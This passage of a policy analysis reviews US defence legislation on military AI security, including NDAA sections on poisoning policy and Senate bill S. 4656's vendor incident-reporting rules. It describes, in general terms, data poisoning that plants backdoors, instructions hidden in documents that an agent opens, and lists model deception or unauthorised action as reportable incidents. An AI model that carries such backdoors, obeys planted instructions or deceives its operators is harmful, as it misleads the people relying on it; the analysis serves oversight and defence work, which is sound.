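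**Section 1512** deals with poisoning most directly. According to Legis1, a website on federal legislation, it requires a cybersecurity and governance policy for all the department's AI within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. The policy must address data poisoning, jailbreaks, counterfeit parts and unauthorised access. The department also had to review how well its policies work and report to Congress on threats and countermeasures by 31 August 2026, according to the machine-written summary of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* in AGORA, a database of AI laws. At the open hearing in March, 12 weeks before the policy was due, nobody asked about its progress.

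**Section 1513** directs the defence secretary to develop a security framework for the AI that the department buys, and to weigh the cost of each requirement against its benefit, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for the section, says the framework will cover supply chains, adversarial tampering, theft and incident reporting, along with the risk of slowing progress. The group believes this "closes a dangerous gap", but it has an interest in presenting its campaign as a success.

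The section applies mainly to the government. A vendor has to meet a requirement only once the department writes it into a contract, and officials could decide that an expensive requirement is not worth the cost. They could easily argue this about protections against poisoning, because inspecting training data is expensive and the harm is hard to estimate.

Section 1515 gives the department until 18 December 2026 to add AI-related threats to the cybersecurity training of troops and civilian staff (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1515*, 2025). By then GenAI.mil will have been open for a year. Training could help with spoofing, since users who know that documents can carry hidden instructions may be more careful about which files they let an agent open.

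The Act also creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists a subtitle on AI in the Act.

### Drafts for 2027

On 15 June 2026, committees in both chambers of Congress reported drafts of the FY2027 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), *S. 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026) and *H.R. 8800* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both drafts as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy after disputes about the Iran war and the dismissal of senior officers.

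A draft proposal from a House Armed Services subcommittee resembles what Lospinoso requested in 2023. It would expand a demonstration, begun under the 2026 Act, of near real-time monitoring on weapon systems. Such monitoring might catch an intruder who alters a vehicle's sensor data, but it would not show that someone had corrupted a model's training data months earlier.

### Senate bill S. 4656

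The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would require AI vendors to tell the Pentagon when something goes wrong. Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat who sits on the Armed Services Committee, introduced the bill (S. 4656) on 2 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to that committee. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

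The reportable incidents include:

- theft of a model's parameters, or credible evidence of an attempt;
- attempts by a foreign adversary to gain access or influence, for example through an insider;
- a compromise of the software, hardware, cloud or data supply chain that could affect a model provided to the department;
- poisoning or unauthorised alteration of training data, fine-tuning data, retrieval collections, system prompts, safety filters or the means of updating a model;
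- discovery of a backdoor or another serious vulnerability;
- worrying behaviour that the vendor had not disclosed, such as deception or unauthorised action.

The vendor would have to send a first report to the under secretary for research and engineering within 72 hours of discovering any of the first four, or within seven days for the last two. A vendor would therefore have three days to report a backdoor it had traced to poisoned data, but a week if it didn't know the backdoor's origin. The report would have to describe the suspected method, what the attacker had altered and the possible effect on military missions.

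The secretary would pass the report to the CDAO, the chief information officer, Cyber Command, the National Security Agency's AI Security Center and others. The two offices whose roles the Inspector General found confused would then at least have the same facts, although the bill does not say which of them should investigate. The secretary would have another seven days to inform the armed services committees.

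These duties would apply to vendors through their contracts. New contracts would need a reporting clause starting 30 days after the bill became law, and the department would have to add the clause to older ones within 90 days. The bill sets no separate penalty for a late report.

It also has rules for "high-consequence" uses, including AI that combines intelligence or recommends targets for lethal operations. An official ranked at least as high as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve each such use in writing. Before that, the department would have to test the system under realistic conditions, "including adversarial conditions where feasible", and prepare logs, continuous monitoring and fallback procedures. These requirements are close to the defences that experiments support, but "where feasible" gives the department a lot of discretion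 over adversarial testing.

The bill would also restrict autonomous weapons and the use of AI to analyse people in the United States. Those limits resemble the contract terms that the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic, so the bill may lose votes over them. Congress could avoid that dispute by moving the reporting rules into a defence authorization act.

### Do the requirements answer the threats?

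| Threat | Who raised it at the hearings | 2026 Act | S. 4656 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Lospinoso in 2023; Rosen in general terms in 2026 | The department's policy must address it | Vendor reports it within 72 hours of discovery |
| Altered objects and pictures | Lospinoso | The framework covers "adversarial tampering", according to ARI | Adversarial testing of high-consequence uses, where feasible |
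| Theft of models | Matheny | The framework covers theft, according to ARI | Vendor reports it within 72 hours of discovery |
| Forged evidence | Manchin | Possibly through staff training | No specific duty |
| Instructions hidden in documents | Nobody in the open sessions | The policy must address jailbreaks, a related attack | Covers corrupted retrieval collections; other files are unclear |

The laws fit Matheny's concern best, because a company can often tell that somebody has broken into its servers, and a contract can require it to guard them. Poisoning is harder to regulate because the vendor may never find out. Under S. 4656, the time allowed for reporting starts at discovery, and the bill does not require anyone to search. If a company found a backdoor two years after an enemy planted it, Congress could hear two years and two weeks after the attack without anyone having missed a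 deadline. A vendor that looked less carefully would also have less to report. The bill would work better if it also required regular searches, such as tests of whether the vendor's filters catch documents that an independent team has planted.

The poisoning clause could also produce too many reports, because it sets no minimum size and web data is full of deliberate manipulation. Common Crawl contains articles from the Pravda network, so the clause, read literally, might require a report from every vendor that trains on that archive. The bill requires the secretary to issue guidance on which incidents are serious enough to report. That guidance would need to keep harmless cases from overwhelming the department without excluding attacks that use only a few hundred documents, which may be enough to create a backdoor.

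Another weakness is that the reporting duty covers only companies that supply "frontier" models, and the defence secretary decides which models count. Google and OpenAI would be obvious candidates. A small contractor that labels images for a specialised detector might not be covered, although its data is an easier target for an insider. If the military downloads an open model and runs it without a contractor, there is no vendor to report anything.

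The rules for high-consequence uses have a similar gap. In the case of the Chinese ship, an analyst used a chatbot to write an intelligence report, and the planned operation was a boarding. Whether that counts as support for "lethal targeting" is debatable. The bill's definition of high-consequence uses mentions time-sensitive decision support and essential logistics, but the list of categories the secretary must designate omits both.

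Spoofing through documents gets the least attention, although the experiments suggest that it is easier than poisoning a commercial model. A rule against jailbreaks targets users who misuse a model, and may not protect a user whose captured file contains instructions to the model. The clause in S. 4656 on retrieval collections would probably cover a false report planted in a unit's database. It is much less clear whether the clause would cover an enemy's own web page found by a search tool, because nobody has altered anything without permission. Vendors may not see these attacks, since they happen in the customer's files. The bill requires the secretary to notify Congress of incidents that the department discovers itself, but does not require the department to look for them.

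The public might learn little from any of this. S. 4656 requires the secretary to protect classified information, trade secrets and details of vulnerabilities, which is sensible while a weakness remains unfixed. Officials and the two committees could find out whether anyone had poisoned a military model, but if no incidents were made public, outsiders still wouldn't know whether none had occurred or they had been kept secret.
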